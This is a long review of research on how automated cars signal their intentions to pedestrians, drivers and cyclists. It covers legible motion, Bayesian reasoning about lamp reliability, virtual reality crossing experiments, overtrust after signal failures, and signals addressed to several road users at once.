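*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes an experiment that provides some evidence for the model. Participants watched for threats while following the progress of a simulated supply-carrying robot for soldiers on a display. They understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its future state better when the display covered all three levels than when it covered the first two, and they reported no extra workload. Adding details about uncertainty brought no further benefit, perhaps because the task did not require them.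 Participants trusted the robot most with all three levels, but this alone does not show that their trust was better calibrated. In another experiment that the paper reviews, greater transparency slowed operators and increased their workload.

These results are encouraging for riders, who have time to read a screen. A pedestrian with two seconds to decide needs a message even shorter than Chen's short version, such as "stopping" or "about to move". The projected result can still be important, because "waiting for remote help" describes only the present, and the pedestrian also needs to know that the car may set off without further notice.

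The second level loses most of its original purpose, because an operator uses the reasons to catch a mistake and overrule the system, which a rider cannot do. Reasons may still help a rider predict how long a stop will last, and the respect argument supports giving them anyway. The experiments with passengers address whether they help in practice. The 2018 paper also proposes two-way transparency, in which a person can correct the agent's priorities. A rider could do a little of this by telling support staff that the van ahead has just started unloading furniture, but it's harder to see how a pedestrian could.

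### Predictable and legible motion

All of these theories concern displays, at least in part, but a car can also convey its next move by how it drives. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) showed that predictability and legibility can conflict, though they seem similar. Motion is predictable if it matches what observers expect when they already know the goal, and legible if it reveals the goal early to observers who do not know it.

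When two bottles stand close together and a robot hand reaches straight for the one on the right, its motion is predictable, but for most of the way it could be heading for either bottle. If the hand first swings out to the right, its path is less expected, but its goal is clear much sooner.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, turned this into mathematics. They assume that observers expect efficient motion, so a path that would be a wasteful way to reach one goal is evidence for another. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal from the path so far:

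> P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | goal) × P(goal)

The legibility of the whole path is the probability that the observer assigns to the true goal, averaged over time, with early moments weighted most:

> legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

For example, f(t) can be T − t, where T is the duration of the movement. The weight then falls steadily from T at the start to zero at the end. A score of 1 would mean that the observer was certain of the true goal throughout.

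Dragan and Srinivasa's idea extends naturally to cars, though they did not test them. Suppose a car has two possible goals, stopping before a crossing or driving through it. Slowing down early would waste time if the car were going to drive through, so it is evidence that the car will yield. The table compares two cars that both take four seconds to stop. The percentages are invented and show a pedestrian's estimate, during each second, of the chance that the car will yield.

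| Second | Average weight (T − t) | Car that brakes early | Car that brakes late |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 2.5 | 80% | 30% |
| Third | 1.5 | 90% | 20% |
| Fourth | 0.5 | 100% | 90% |
| Legibility score | | 0.70 | 0.41 |

Both cars yield, and by the end both pedestrians are fairly sure of it. But the first pedestrian can start planning the crossing about two seconds earlier. The late-braking car gets little credit for making its intention clear in the last second, because the information has lost most of its value by then.

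In the robot experiments, legible motion had a real but small advantage. Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online and showed them videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot or a human reaching for one of two objects. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. On a score that rewarded early correct answers, legible paths averaged 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would have given 2.5. A separate group rated how well each path matched their expectations. The predictable, more direct path matched better for the dot and the human, but not for the robot. The researchers then asked five more people how they expected the robot to reach and got five different answers. People have seen many more cars brake than robots reach, so their expectations of cars are probably more alike.

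In a second experiment, with 297 usable responses, moderately exaggerated paths were easier to read than the direct one, but exaggerating further brought no added benefit. In a follow-up, people who saw the most extreme path were more likely to think the robot was heading for neither object. A car that brakes very early could similarly confuse a pedestrian, who may think it is dropping somebody off or has broken down.

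Designers can also use motion to mislead. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extends the same mathematics to deception. A robotaxi could edge forward to make pedestrians wait, even though its software would yield if they stepped out. This might save the rider a few seconds, but it would leave pedestrians with a less accurate idea of what the car will do.

### Adding a lamp to the brakes

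Bayes' rule also shows how a pedestrian could combine a car's motion with an external signal. Suppose the car has an intention cue, unlike a marker lamp: a lamp meant to light up when the car is going to yield. The pedestrian starts with odds of 1 to 1 that the car will yield.

If the odds that a car will yield are even before it brakes, and this kind of braking is four times as common among cars that yield as among cars that do not, the braking raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent.

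Then the lamp comes on. The pedestrian believes that it is lit in 95 per cent of yielding cases and 5 per cent of the others, a ratio of 19 to 1. Multiplying the earlier odds of 4 to 1 by 19 gives 76 to 1, or about a 99 per cent probability of yielding.

Now suppose the car keeps its speed instead, which favours "not yielding" by 4 to 1, but the lamp is lit. The lamp outweighs the motion, so the odds of yielding are 1/4 × 19, or 4.75 to 1, and the pedestrian is still about 83 per cent confident that the car will stop.

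That confidence is justified only if the lamp is as reliable as the pedestrian thinks. If it is actually lit in 30 per cent of non-yielding cases, its ratio is only 95 to 30, or about 3.2 to 1. The odds of the car stopping are then about 0.79 to 1, a probability of about 44 per cent, so the pedestrian expects the car to stop when it is more likely to drive on.

The same unreliable lamp does much less harm when the car is also braking. The actual chance that the car will yield is then about 93 per cent, not far below the 99 per cent that the pedestrian believes. Overtrust in a signal is therefore most dangerous when the signal conflicts with the car's motion, as researchers have arranged in experiments with failing signals. Operators should measure how often the lamp is lit on cars that do not yield, as well as on cars that do.

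Multiplying the ratios assumes that, among cars that yield, those that brake early are no more likely than the rest to have the lamp on, and that the same is true among cars that do not yield. This is doubtful, because the same software may control both the lamp and the brakes. If the lamp came on whenever the car braked, it would add no information for a pedestrian who had already seen the braking, and the right figure would stay at 80 per cent. A lit lamp on a car that is not slowing may also be a sign of a fault, in which case even 44 per cent could be too high.

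The example leaves out the consequences of a mistake, which are far worse for stepping out wrongly than for waiting a few seconds unnecessarily. It also leaves out the cyclist who may overtake the stopped car, and the possibility that the lamp is meant for somebody else. It does not show that people combine evidence in this way, or that they notice and understand the lamp. It also treats the car's decision as fixed, but a real car may brake because the pedestrian has stepped into the road.

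## Experiments with pedestrians: whether an external signal helps and what it should say

Researchers mostly use virtual reality to test whether people notice a signal on an approaching car and cross sooner because of it. A virtual car cannot injure anyone, and it brakes the same way every time.

### How a crossing experiment works

The participant puts on a headset and sees a street from the kerb. Cars drive past until an automated one slows down and stops. Its external signal works in some trials and stays off in others. The car moves the same way in both, so researchers can attribute a consistent difference between the two kinds of trial to the signal. In most recent studies, every participant goes through all the conditions in varying order. Cheaper experiments use videos or pictures on a screen.

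Some experiments measure how pedestrians behave. Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024), in *Hello, is it me you’re Stopping for?*, recorded how often their 30 participants crossed, how long they took to start and how often a virtual car hit them. The car sometimes slowed for the pedestrian and sometimes for traffic ahead, which can look much alike from the kerb. Other experiments measure pedestrians' judgements. Zhanguzhinova, Makó and colleagues (2023), in *Communication between Autonomous Vehicles and Pedestrians*, had 51 people decide when it was safe to cross in front of a car with a red and green sign. Researchers usually also use questionnaires to collect ratings of safety, trust and mental effort.

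Starting to cross sooner is an improvement only if the car is going to stop, so a good experiment also includes cars that drive on. De Clercq and colleagues (2019) included both in *External Human-Machine Interfaces on Automated Vehicles*. According to Carmona, Guindel and colleagues (2021), in *eHMI*, the 28 participants stood on a virtual kerb and watched automated cars with and without signals. The participants held down a button for as long as they felt safe to cross.

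*External Human–Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Communication* (Rouchitsas and Alm, 2019) describes four signals: front brake lights, a bar of light moving from side to side, a line that curved into a smile, and the text "WALK" or "DON'T WALK". When the car yielded, people felt safe for longer with a signal than without one. When it did not yield, the signals made no difference, perhaps because people could already tell from the car's steady speed that it would not stop.

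Dey, Matviienko and colleagues (2021) then studied how a signal and the car's motion work together. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that they found signals help most when the car is moving slowly or its intention is hard to see. This fits the earlier Bayes' rule example, where a lamp adds most when the car's motion leaves the odds near even.

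### Feeling safer and crossing sooner

People fairly reliably give better ratings when a yielding car signals. In *eHMI for All* (Colley, Kopp and colleagues, 2026), 40 people played a pedestrian, a driver with a steering wheel, and a cyclist on a stationary bicycle. The automated car had a cyan light band on all four sides that blinked when the car was yielding. With the band working, average felt safety rose from 0.64 to 1.62 on a scale from −3 to +3. Trust rose from 2.97 to 3.72 out of 5, and mental demand fell from 10.2 to 7.8 out of 20.

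Behaviour changed less, and not always in the same direction. Pedestrians did not step into the road any sooner with the band. Drivers in a deadlock at an unmarked junction, where three cars each had to give way to another, entered it 1.3 seconds sooner. Cyclists riding straight on while automated cars turned across their path took 1.4 seconds longer to enter the junction, and in two of the three traffic conditions they also looked at the automated cars more. They may have been sensibly cautious, but the signal may also have distracted them.

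Colley and colleagues conclude that one design can serve all three groups, because ratings in every role were higher with the band than without it. But nobody in the experiment saw a signal designed for cyclists, so the results don't show whether the band is as good as one.

Pedestrians may have gained no time because the band came on too late, as some participants complained. A signal that starts only when the car has stopped confirms what the pedestrian can already see, so Colley and colleagues recommend starting it when the car is three to five seconds away.

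In *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* (Xu, Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues, 2026), the signals came on as the car began to slow, and people stepped out sooner. Half of the 32 participants were deaf or hard of hearing. Each had to cross in front of a stream of nine human-driven cars and one automated car. Only the automated car stopped, though the researchers had said that any of the cars might. The table gives averages for both groups together, with and without spoken messages.

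| Visual signal | Trust (1 to 5) | Felt safety (−3 to +3) | Seconds from first braking to stepping out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.30 | 0.27 | 7.10 |
| Light strip | 3.78 | 1.30 | 6.36 |
| Light strip and text | 4.30 | 2.12 | 6.03 |
| Light strip and symbol | 4.25 | 2.01 | 6.09 |

All three signals saved time compared with no signal, up to about a second. Adding text or a symbol to the light strip considerably raised trust and how safe people felt, but saved only about 0.3 seconds more. No virtual car hit anyone in 512 crossings, but this is not very informative because every car that signalled also stopped.

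### A sign that appears only when needed

An early signal can also make pedestrians pay less attention to other traffic. In one part of the experiment by Sun and colleagues, with 32 participants, an automated car approached at 7 metres per second and yielded, while a human-driven car approached in the other lane. A fixed-distance sign showed "WALK" once the automated car was within 25 metres, nearly a second and a half before it began braking at 15 metres. With the sign, people began to cross 5.44 seconds after first looking at the car, compared with 6.90 seconds without it. But they rated their attention to the surrounding traffic at 6.25 out of 10 with the sign and 7.31 without it.

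Sun and colleagues tried to keep the time saving without the distraction. Their adaptive sign lights up only when the car and the pedestrian seem to disagree about who goes first. From both parties' distances and speeds, the software estimates what each is likely to do. The researchers trained it on 275 encounters between vehicles and pedestrians, which drones had filmed at intersections. Each party gets a value, s, near 1 if it seems about to go first and near 0 if it seems about to wait. The software combines the two:

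> cooperation score = s(car) × [1 − s(pedestrian)] + s(pedestrian) × [1 − s(car)]

If the pedestrian is at 0.95 and the car at 0.05, the score is about 0.91. The pedestrian seems set to go first and the car to wait, so the sign stays dark. If both are at 0.05, each is waiting for the other and the score is only about 0.1. The sign appears when the score is below 0.9 and both seem set to do the same thing, whether wait or go.

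With the adaptive sign, people started crossing after 4.79 seconds and rated their attention to other traffic at 7.00, close to the rating without a sign. The advantage over no sign is convincing, but the 0.65-second advantage over the fixed sign in starting time is less so. That difference is small compared with the variation between people, and an ordinary unpaired t-test on the reported averages and spreads would not rule out chance.

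In another part of the experiment, the car drove on without yielding. The adaptive sign showed "DON'T WALK" in only 17 of 32 trials, because in the other trials the pedestrian already seemed to be waiting. With the adaptive sign, people began to stop 2.17 seconds after first looking at the car, compared with 2.96 seconds with the fixed sign and 3.04 seconds with no sign.

Outside the laboratory, the adaptive sign makes the absence of a message ambiguous. The software may have found no disagreement, it may not have detected the pedestrian, or the car may have no such sign. Pedestrians who are used to the sign may wait for a message that never comes.

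### Automated mode, intention, detection or instruction

In a video experiment by Ackermann, Beggiato and colleagues (2019), which Rouchitsas and Alm describe, participants rated 20 signals added to footage of an approaching automated car. They found messages about automated mode more ambiguous and less comfortable to deal with than advice to the pedestrian.

In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the automated car had a cyan lamp on the windscreen to show that it was driving itself. This lamp stayed on in the condition without a visual signal, where only the strip and the display were switched off. The differences in the table therefore show roughly the effect of adding an intention cue to a marker lamp. With the cue, pedestrians waited over a second less and felt a good deal safer. A lamp that shows only automated mode may still be useful to police officers or to drivers following the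 car, but it does little to help pedestrians cross.

The evidence conflicts on perception cues, which show pedestrians that the car has detected them. Before their headset experiment, Xu and colleagues showed videos of six designs to two focus groups, whose 12 members included six people who were deaf or hard of hearing, along with researchers and designers. A small cyan square on the windscreen that pointed at the pedestrian and followed them across the road came last, with an average rank of 5.5 out of 6. Participants found it much more mentally demanding than a light strip. In a parking-garage experiment that Rouchitsas and Alm review, participants rated knowing the car's intention as more important than knowing whether it had detected them. But pedestrians and cyclists at live demonstrations of a Level 4 vehicle considered detection more important.

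Part of the disagreement may come from the designs, since a small moving square is hard to understand whatever its message. It also matters how much people trust the sensors. Someone who doubts that the car can see them has good reason to ask about that first. People who take detection for granted, which is easy to do in a virtual street, want to know whether the car will stop.

Instructions such as "walk" do well in experiments because they tell pedestrians what to do, whereas pedestrians have to work that out for themselves from a message such as "stopping". A hard-of-hearing participant in the study by Xu and colleagues complained that the light alone showed what the car was doing but not what the pedestrian should do. Ackermann and colleagues likewise found that people recognised advice more easily than information about the car's mode.

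Reviewers still recommend vehicle-state messages. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that participants sometimes prefer instructions, but report a consensus among reviews against using them. The main reason, given by Rouchitsas and Alm, is that two pedestrians near the same car may need to do different things. A car can also reliably report only its own plans. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, the automated car was yielding when the sign showed "WALK", but it had no control over the human-driven car in the other lane. Xu and colleagues' focus groups also worried about who would be liable if someone followed the advice and got hurt.

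Participants' preference for instructions is weak evidence against these reasons. In a typical experiment, the instruction is correct, the only pedestrian present is the one it is meant for, and nobody has to answer for the consequences. Participants therefore experience the convenience of instructions without the drawbacks. Designers should treat the preference as a demand for clarity and try to meet it with plain words about the car.

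Even so, the wording may not determine what people understand. In a video experiment reviewed by Rouchitsas and Alm, a car showed a zebra-crossing sign with either "OK!" or "GO!". The first reads as reassurance and the second as a command, but participants crossed equally often. Xu and colleagues intended their walking figure to show that the car had stopped, but seven of the 32 participants took it as advice to cross. Xu and colleagues recommend avoiding symbols that look like traffic signs unless the public has learned what they mean on a car.

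### Light, text, symbols and sound

A light strip is visible from far away and needs no translation, but people have to learn what it means. In interviews by Xu and colleagues, 25 of 32 participants said something positive about the strip, yet eight did not find it understandable and four admitted to guessing. Older experiments found the same weakness. Of the designs Rouchitsas and Alm describe from one headset study, light strips were the least effective and least satisfying.

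Text is the easiest to understand, if people can read it. Thirty participants liked the words "SLOWING" and "STOPPED". In an earlier comparison, people identified the car's intention more accurately from text than from a smile, a flashing light, a projected crosswalk or headlamps that acted as eyes. But words are hard to read at a distance and take time to process. They also exclude young children and people who don't read the language. One deaf participant pointed out that English is not the preferred language of some people who sign.

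Symbols avoid the language problem, but pedestrians again have to guess at some of the meanings. Fourteen of the 32 participants found the symbols unclear or abstract, especially a standing figure meant to show that the car was slowing. In another study, traffic lights, traffic signs and drawings of children holding "GO" or "STOP" placards worked well for children aged seven to ten, who found a car with human features the hardest to recognise.

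A light combined with text gives people something to notice from afar and something to read up close. Recordings of where participants looked suggest that they used the light first and then the text. Xu and colleagues recommend this combination as a starting point over a light with a symbol, mainly because people might treat the symbol as a traffic sign. They never showed text or a symbol alone, so we can't tell from their experiment how much the light adds to the text.

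Sound reaches people who are not looking at the car or cannot see it. Deb, Strawderman and Carruth (2018) found that participants preferred a spoken "safe to cross" to music or a horn. The horn made people cross more slowly than no sound, presumably because a horn normally means danger. Abstract sounds, like abstract lights, are ambiguous. When Dey, Senan and colleagues (2024) tested a bell in a video study, some people heard a friendly invitation and others an urgent warning. They also found that light and sound together worked no better than one of them alone.

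In the headset experiment by Xu and colleagues, the car said "I'm deaccelerating" and then "I'm stopped" in half of the conditions. With speech, average trust rose from 3.74 to 4.08 and felt safety from 1.17 to 1.68, but people did not step out sooner. Speech improved the usefulness rating most when there was no visual signal. When text or a symbol was already displayed, speech mostly repeated it.

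Only nine of the 16 deaf and hard-of-hearing participants said they could hear the speech. None of the four who used British Sign Language could make out the words in most conditions. Two heard a sound but could interpret it only when the car also displayed text. One of the other two heard the message only when the researchers replayed it after the experiment, perhaps because crossing had taken up all their attention. A hearing person concentrating on traffic could miss a message in the same way.

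Deaf and hard-of-hearing participants looked at the automated car for an average of 4.95 seconds, compared with 3.32 seconds for hearing participants. Xu and colleagues suspect that the deaf and hard-of-hearing participants were more cautious, which is plausible because people who can't hear an approaching car have to look for it. But that group was also 20 years older on average, and the study cannot separate the two explanations. It provides stronger evidence that speech alone would leave some people with no message. A light alone would leave blind pedestrians without one, so a signal for the general public needs both a visual and an audible form, even if most people use only one.

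### What hundreds of studies agree on

In July 2025, Tran and colleagues searched four databases and found 2,400 records. They kept 512 publications after screening and added another 108 from the reference lists of earlier reviews. The first author screened everything twice and coded the publications by hand, while a second author checked a random tenth of the screening.

The research concentrates heavily on pedestrians and passenger cars. Pedestrians feature in 424 publications, drivers in 73 and cyclists in 51. Passenger cars feature in 407, while all goods vehicles together, including delivery robots, feature in 28. Light is the most common type of design, with 163 publications, followed by displays with 153. Sound features in 44. Advice based on this work is therefore much more reliable for a car at a crossing than for a robot on a pavement.

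Tran and colleagues compared the conclusions of 55 reviews and taxonomies. These broadly agree that pedestrians and automated vehicles need some way to interact, that messages should be easy to understand, and that they should describe the vehicle instead of giving orders. They also agree that a vehicle's motion communicates very well but is not enough in every situation. They disagree about whether cars need explicit signals in addition to motion, and about whether light, text, icons or sound works best.

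Agreement among reviews is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experiments, because reviewers often read the same studies. For instance, Tran and colleagues write that studies "consistently show" safer and more efficient interactions with an interface. Their source is the 2019 review by Rouchitsas and Alm. That review covers only 20 experiments and describes one on a real crosswalk where the display did not affect how quickly people decided.

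Some later studies are also exceptions. In *How to improve pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles*, people said they were less willing to use a marked crossing when the car had one of two external designs, but the average fell only from 4.96 to 4.84, too little to matter much in practice. Away from a crossing, where stepping out is riskier, average willingness rose from 2.38 without a signal to 2.82 and 2.71 with the two designs. If that carried over to real behaviour, a signal meant to make crossing safer could encourage people to cross in riskier places.

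A meta-analysis, which pools the effects from many experiments into one estimate, could in principle settle how much signals help. Tran and colleagues considered one but decided against it because studies used the same name for different measures, took place in settings from virtual reality to public roads, and often left out effect sizes. Recent experiments still measure time differently. Xu and colleagues began timing when the car started to slow, while Sun and colleagues began when the pedestrian first looked at the car, so we can't tell whose signal was better by comparing their figures of 6.36 and 5.44 seconds.

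Tran and colleagues propose a "basic eHMI", a small set of features that would be the same on every car, with optional additions for particular places or people, rather than a single best design. They compare it to turn signals, which have a regulated colour and blink rate but come in many styles. This is a reasonable reading of the evidence, because the experiments support a simple, visible sign that the car is yielding but do not show that one shape or wording is best. People can learn an arbitrary signal only if it means the same thing on every car.

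### What a headset leaves out

Participants in the experiment by Colley and colleagues read beforehand that one of the vehicles would stop for them, and they had to work out which one and when. On a street, pedestrians also have to work out whether any car will stop at all. Participants who expect to be let across already think the car is likely to yield, and a signal that is never wrong then makes them almost certain.

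The participants had also just learned what the signal meant. Colley and colleagues write that they left the light band unexplained to test whether it was intuitive, but the introductory text in their appendix says that the strip "will blink as soon as the vehicle intends to let you cross". The results therefore apply to people who know the signal. A visitor who has never seen a robotaxi may not connect a cyan light with yielding.

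Practice with a signal can also make it look more useful than it is. Rouchitsas and Alm describe an experiment in which a green lamp on the front of a car lit up during braking. The lamp helped people detect braking sooner, but once they were used to it, they were slower to detect braking without it. So when an experiment tests the same people with and without a signal, some of the measured benefit may come from their doing worse without it. Varying the order of the trials does not fully remove this effect. The effect also suggests a drawback on real roads, where pedestrians who come to rely on a lamp will still meet many cars without one.

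A mistake in a headset can't injure the participant, and the task often rewards speed. Sun and colleagues, for example, asked participants to cross as quickly as possible without a collision. Someone with a child or a heavy bag may care less about saving a second or two than about avoiding a rare error. Colley and colleagues' participants were all between 21 and 30, and most were students.

The scenes in these experiments often include other traffic, but usually only one automated car has to deal with one real person. Most therefore don't test what happens when a second pedestrian wrongly thinks the signal is for them, or when a second car's signal contradicts the first. Signals that fail need separate experiments, and studies on real streets have found much smaller effects than headset studies suggest. Among the publications they collected, Tran and colleagues list only 10 on real-world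 deployment or on-road testing, and 13 on how people respond as signals become familiar.

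## Experiments with wrong signals and several road users

Pedestrians who have learned to rely on a signal may step out when it is wrong. Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020) measured how often this happens by making a signal fail after it had worked many times (*External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*).

### A light that fails after 18 correct signals

Sixty students and university employees aged 18 to 35 took part at the University of Leeds, in a room where projectors showed a street around them. They could walk freely and see their own bodies. In each trial, an automated car came round a bend at 30 miles per hour, and the participant decided whether to cross the single lane in front of it. A white light band on the car pulsed when the car was going to yield. Participants had read that a lit band meant the car was yielding, and that a car with an unlit band might yield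 or drive on.

In each block of 12 trials, the car yielded six times with the band lit and twice with it dark, and drove on four times with it dark. After three blocks, the band came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept its speed and reached the participant less than three seconds later. The researchers repeated this failure after a fourth block.

At the first failure, 19 of the 53 people in the analysis (36 per cent) were on the road when the car passed. Some were more than a metre into the road, so the virtual car hit them. Nearly everyone had stopped at the kerb first. Some then set off as soon as the light came on, and a few of them noticed in time that the car was not slowing and stepped back. In the 12 earlier trials in which the car had driven on with a dark band, only four people had been on the road as it passed.

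With so few participants, the true figure for similar people could plausibly be from about a quarter to a half. Kaleefathullah and colleagues left out seven people who had repeatedly walked in front of cars that did not yield, but the results were much the same with them included. The simulator had no sound, so participants could not hear that the car was keeping its speed. The researchers had also made the light band brighter because people in pilot tests sometimes overlooked it. On a real street, fewer people might notice the band or know what it meant, so fewer might step into the road because of it.

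The experiment also tested whether a later signal is safer, since it should teach people to check the car's motion. For about half the participants, the band normally came on one second before the car began to brake, and for the rest one second after. The later signal gave no protection at the first failure, when 9 of 25 people in the late group and 10 of 28 in the early group were on the road. It also made people cross later when the car was yielding.

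At the second failure, nobody in the early group was on the road, compared with five in the late group. Kaleefathullah and colleagues suggest that an early light leaves people enough time to check for braking and still benefit from the signal. Their explanation is plausible, but they had predicted the opposite, so someone should repeat the experiment before designers rely on it.

### An experiment in which nobody stepped out

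*Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* (Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz, 2019) reports a more reassuring result. Eighteen people wearing headsets met a car whose display showed either a green walking figure or a yellow hand. In all 207 trials with a correct display, they crossed when they saw the figure and waited when they saw the hand. Nine of them saw a wrong display in the ninth of their 12 trials, and all nine waited.

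However, the experiment is too small to contradict the Leeds result. The error alternated between a green figure on a car that drove on and a yellow hand on a car that stopped, so only four or five people faced the first, dangerous error. Even if each of them had a 36 per cent chance of stepping out, there would be an 11 to 17 per cent chance that none would. The car also drove at 30 kilometres per hour, compared with 48 in Leeds, which gave people more time to notice that it was not braking.

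People who saw the yellow hand kept waiting in front of a car that had stopped, and told the experimenter that the hand was the reason. They trusted the display over the car's motion, though in this case the wrong signal only delayed them.

Lau, Jipp and Oehl (2022), in *How to Communicate with Pedestrians*, report that earlier research on light bands and vehicle motion also found that people relied on the light. They note that because the cars came from the left, the traffic rule "right before left" may have confounded the results by affecting people's willingness to cross.

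### Trust after a failure

Participants in Leeds rated their trust after every trial. The group averages were between 1.64 and 2.38 out of 10 after the failures and rose again at the next correct signal, although the early group's trust stayed somewhat below its previous level during the fourth block. Both groups also stepped into the road later than before.

Trust returned just as quickly in the experiment by Holländer and colleagues, where ratings fell sharply in the ninth trial and recovered in the tenth. The display error also lowered people's confidence in the car overall. But nobody told the experimenter that the display was wrong, and only two of the nine people who saw an error later said that the car had not behaved as expected.

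Such a quick recovery is worrying. Someone in Leeds who had seen 18 correct signals and one wrong one had reason to think that about 5 per cent of signals were wrong, which is far too many to step out relying on the light alone. People's behaviour was more sensible than their ratings, at least in the early group, where everyone stayed out of the car's way the second time. But a pedestrian on a real street may not survive the first failure.

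Repeated wrong signals lower trust by more than earlier correct signals raised it. In *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust*, Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues (2022) showed 36 people videos of a car approaching through a car park at 15 kilometres per hour. A steady light bar in the windscreen meant that the car was driving itself, and a sweeping one meant that it would yield. After 18 videos with correct signals, average trust had risen from 4.75 to 5.32 out of 7. Six of the next 18 signals were wrong, and trust fell to 4.04, while ratings of how safe people felt fell from 5.69 to 4.22. No further correct signals followed, so we can't tell whether trust would have recovered.

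The 17 older participants, aged 65 to 77, trusted the light more overall than the 19 younger ones, with an average of 5.17 compared with 4.29. After the errors, the older group's ratings of the light's usefulness fell less, but the drop in their trust was not reliably smaller, so the evidence that older people adjust too little is mixed. The question still matters because older pedestrians need longer to react and get out of the way.

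Hensch and colleagues report ratings rather than how often people would have followed a wrong signal. In half of the errors, the light signaled that the car would yield, but the car drove past without crossing the pedestrian's path, so following the signal would have been harmless. The error rate of one in three is also much higher than any operator would accept on the street. People notice errors that frequent, but rare ones may not reduce their trust.

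### One light, two pedestrians and a cyclist

A signal can work correctly and still mislead someone it is not meant for. Suppose Ana and Ben are standing at the same kerb, Ben 20 metres further along, and a cyclist is riding behind an automated car.

1. The car detects Ana, stops for her and turns on a light that means "go ahead". Ana starts to cross.
2. Ben sees the light and assumes that it is for him. He hesitates, then steps out.
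3. The cyclist sees the light on the side of the car and takes it as an invitation to overtake. The car hides Ana, who is about to walk into the cyclist's path.
4. Ana reaches the other side, and the car prepares to leave. Its software planned the stop around Ana, but Ben is now in the road.

The car may still detect Ben and wait, but his safety now depends on it doing so, and he couldn't tell that from the light.

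*Scoping Out the Scalability Issues of Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (Tran, Parker and Tomitsch, 2024) reviews 54 papers, 30 of which discuss whom a signal addresses. In a virtual reality experiment by Dey and colleagues (2021), signals that did not single anyone out made participants more willing to cross than no signal did, even when the car was stopping for another pedestrian. By contrast, in a study of a shared space, where cars and pedestrians mix without separate lanes, most participants noticed a light signal but did not think it was for them, although nobody else was there.

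The car may also be stopping for something other than a person. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues (2024), flashing headlights led to more collisions when the car was slowing for a traffic light 34 metres beyond the pedestrian. To the pedestrian, this looks much like the failure in Leeds, since the car's light comes on and the car drives past. Kaleefathullah and colleagues make the same comparison and recommend teaching people that a signal may be for someone else.

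### Several cars with different signals

On a two-lane road, a car in the near lane might stop and show a pulsing white band while a car of another make approaches in the far lane with a steady cyan one. A pedestrian has to work out what each light means, which car it belongs to and whether both cars will wait.

In one experiment in the 2024 review by Tran and colleagues, each car projected its own crosswalk onto the road. Participants spent longer standing in the near lane while they waited for the far one to clear. Sound has similar problems. When two cars arrived together and both played a spoken message, some people heard only one message or an echo.

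More signals do not necessarily make a message clearer. Another study combined lights on the street, a printed hand on the vehicle and a phone alert. Participants found this confusing and slow because they waited for all three signals to match.

Some designers fear that people will watch the cars with signals and overlook the rest. Sun and colleagues found that people reported paying less attention to other traffic when an automated car showed a "WALK" sign early. But in a virtual reality study with mixed traffic, participants were more cautious towards vehicles without an interface. Both findings could be right if people are slower to notice vehicles without an interface but distrust them once they do.

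### What might fix it

A message about the vehicle's state, such as "stopping", avoids giving Ben an instruction that suits only Ana. But the light band in Leeds also showed a message about the vehicle, and a third of the participants went into the road in response to it.

Directed signals show whom a message is for. *Designing Wearable Augmented Reality Concepts to Support Scalability in Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) describes a prototype disk, visible from all sides, with eyes and dots that acknowledge several people or groups at once. Lyft and Uber have patented displays that adapt to a person's position. A directed signal must be easy to understand as well as accurate. Focus groups run by Xu and colleagues ranked a square that followed the pedestrian last of six designs. Phones and augmented reality glasses could give each person a private message, but would leave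 out anyone without such a device.

Road projection shows where a message applies. A line across Ana's part of the road is less likely than a roof light to draw Ben into the road. But a projected zebra crossing can lead people into the next lane, where the car can't control traffic. *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) suggests widening the projection to cover both lanes, with automated cars coordinating their signals. Pedestrians would then see one signal for the whole road, but it would be unsafe to follow if a human-driven car ignored it.

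A projected path shows only where the car is meant to go. *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces* (2025) argues that people in shared spaces need to anticipate a car's movements in more detail than a yielding signal allows. The projection gives Ben, Ana and the cyclist the same true information, and each of them can work out whether the path crosses their own route.

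Designers could also make the light come on only while the car is braking, so that it never contradicts the car's motion. This would have prevented the failure in Leeds, but a light that only repeats the braking adds no information, as the Bayes' rule example showed. The light would still mislead someone when the car brakes for a traffic light further on.

### How reliable a signal would have to be

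A signal prevents an accident when a pedestrian who would have misread a car's motion stays on the kerb because the signal is unlit, but it causes one when it leads a pedestrian to step in front of a car that does not stop.

Consider only cars that will not yield to a particular pedestrian. Let *a* be the chance that the pedestrian steps out if cars have no signals, *d* the chance if the car has a signal and it is dark, and *w* the chance if the signal is wrongly lit. If the signal is wrongly lit on a share *q* of these cars, adding it makes stepping out less likely only if:

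> (1 − q) × d + q × w < a

Provided that *w* is larger than *d*, this means:

> q < (a − d) ÷ (w − d)

The first failure in Leeds suggests a value of about 0.36 for *w*. As an invented example, suppose that without signals people step out in front of 1 in 10,000 cars that will not yield, and that a dark signal halves this to 1 in 20,000. The signal then reduces risk only if it is wrongly lit on fewer than about 1 in 7,200 of these cars. If it were wrongly lit on 1 in 100, people would step out about 36 times as often as they would with no signal. If people stepped out ten times as often without signals, and a dark signal again halved the rate, the limit would be about 1 in 720.

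The experiments do not provide *a* or the difference between *a* and *d*. All the participants in Leeds knew about the light band from the start, so there was no comparison group of people who had never had a signal. If a dark signal does not make people more careful, no error rate above zero is low enough. People were cautious towards vehicles without an interface, which suggests that a dark signal may help, but does not show how much.

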